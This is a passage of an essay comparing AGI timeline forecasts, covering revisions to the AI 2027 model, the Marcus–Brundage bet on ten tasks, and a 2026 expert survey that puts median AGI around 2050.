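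The forecasters acknowledged in December 2025 that the formula for m contained a mistake. They had meant the part of the speed-up above 1 to grow exponentially, from 0.1 to 7.5. The speed-up halfway through should have been 1.87, but their code produced 3.06. With the intended formula, the simplified calculation gives 28 months instead of 22. In the full model, the mistake had made the median forecast about nine months earlier.

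A more basic objection is to the row for "anything else". *Comments on AI 2027* argues that people are bad at guessing which abilities a job requires, so they discover new gaps once a system has crossed the old ones. One reply is that earlier benchmarks were more obviously far from real work than RE-Bench is, although people once thought the same of chess. Given this objection, Lifland's allowance of 5.5 months for everything he had not thought of looks small. He seems to have partly agreed, because his overall forecast, which allowed for factors outside the model, was 2030.

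### How the dates moved

Lifland changed the model in May 2025, after outside criticism. The largest change was a better treatment of diminishing returns in software research, and his median moved from December 2028 to March 2030. In December, AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) replaced the whole method and put full coding automation three to five years later than the original model had.

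AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) brought Kokotajlo's median forecast for an "automated coder" forward from late 2029 to mid-2028. This milestone is slightly easier to reach than the superhuman coder, and it arrives when a leading company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI to write code.

By August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) no longer relied mainly on time horizons, because nobody knows what horizon would amount to full automation, or whether any finite horizon would (*Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*). They preferred to extrapolate "uplift", the factor by which AI speeds up programmers. Kokotajlo put uplift at 2, and assumed that the amount above 1 doubles every five months and that full automation arrives when uplift reaches 20. The amount above 1 would then have to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.25 doublings, or about 21 months,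 and gives a date of May 2028. After weighing other methods too, the three forecasters gave median dates of November 2027 (Kokotajlo), January 2029 (Halstead) and January 2030 (Lifland).

The latest and most dramatic revision came in November, when Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, responded to METR's estimate that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as in the past, mostly because of AI. They calculated that AI alone had sped up progress by a factor of 1.7. Three months earlier, even their most aggressive forecast had put the chance of such a large speed-up below 4%. Unless companies or governments deliberately slow down, all of them now expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027, meaning that a company would do better with AI researchers alone than with the world's best human researchers and no AI.

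Within 20 months, the group's forecasts moved later by years and then earlier again, and the milestone changed twice, which is a good reason to ignore the precision of any single date. The scenario has held up better than its critics might have expected. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the predicted pace, and they later raised the figure to 75%. They were grading their own work, but a forecast with an error of that size is still informative. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland says his overall guess of 2030 now looks more accurate than the first model's 2028.

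### A bet with human judges

The bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage avoids some of these problems by relying on people's judgement. Marcus and Brundage, in *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?*, agreed in December 2024 on ten tasks, and Brundage wins if AI can do eight of them by the end of 2027:

- **What an ordinary adult can do:** follow a new film; answer questions about a new novel; write accurate short biographies and obituaries; learn almost any new video game within hours
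- **What an expert can do:** write persuasive legal briefs without invented cases; produce more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code for a client who is not an expert
- **What only the best people can do:** write Pulitzer-calibre books; write Oscar-calibre screenplays; make Nobel-calibre scientific discoveries; turn mathematical proofs into a form that a computer can check

Ten completely separate systems would not count, though developers may adapt a system to a task at reasonable cost. The judges may credit a task that is clearly feasible even if nobody has tried it, so the bet cannot stall the way the Metaculus question has over an old Atari game. But the outcome depends on what a few people consider "Pulitzer-caliber".

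Only six tasks are below the top tier, so Brundage needs at least two of the hardest four to win. AI now looks likely to succeed at checkable proofs, since a Claude model has formalised the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. He would then also need a book, a screenplay or a scientific discovery. The judges might have to decide whether a result such as the proof of the Riemann hypothesis counts as a scientific discovery, and how much of it people contributed. Hardly any human could pass, so the bet requires more than most definitions of general intelligence do.

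If Brundage loses, he gives $20,000 to a charity Marcus chooses, and if he wins, Marcus gives $2,000 to a charity Brundage chooses. At those odds, Brundage should accept only if he thinks his chance of winning is above 20,000/22,000, or 91%. But both men have promised to donate their own stakes whatever happens, so the bet only decides who chooses the charity. In January 2025, the 54 forecasters on Metaculus' *Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage* gave Brundage a 17% chance. That was long before AI proved any major theorems, so the forecast is a poor guide to his chances now.

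### Experts who say 2050

The latest dates come from a survey with a demanding definition. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) defines AGI as a commercially available system that meets two conditions:

- In every mainly non-physical occupation, it outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks.
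- It costs no more than five times as much as the equivalent human labour.

In April and May 2026, the institute asked its panel when most of its members would agree that such a system exists. The median answer was 2050 among experts and 2047 among superforecasters, people with excellent records in forecasting tournaments.

Both dates assume that AGI arrives before 2100, and the median expert gave that an 80% chance. The chance of AGI by 2050 is therefore about 0.8 × 0.5 = 40%. By the same calculation, the chance is about 20% by 2039, the experts' lower quartile, and about 60% by 2065, their upper quartile. It passes 50% in roughly 2057.

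The panel's short-term forecasts were too cautious. The median expert expected the longest time horizon at 80% reliability to reach 3.4 hours by the end of 2026. Before the survey closed, METR measured 3 hours and 6 minutes for Anthropic's Mythos model. This gives only modest reason to suspect that the long-term dates are also too late, because software tasks are a small part of "every mainly non-physical occupation".

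Much of the gap between 2027 and 2050 comes from different definitions. Weakly general AI has to do four tasks, while the panel's AGI has to do nearly all the work in every office job. But definitions don't explain the whole gap, because Lifland and colleagues also give a 35–65% chance that AI will be better than top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. That standard is higher than the panel's, yet the date is about twenty years earlier. The panel's conditions about cost and commercial release could account for only a little of this difference.

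The remaining disagreement is about how AI will develop. Lifland and colleagues expect AI to keep speeding up AI research, closing the remaining gaps faster and faster. Someone who expects data, slow experiments or work without clear feedback to hold that process back will forecast a much later date. If 2027 ends with neither a superhuman AI researcher nor a deliberate slowdown, the case for the early dates will be much weaker.
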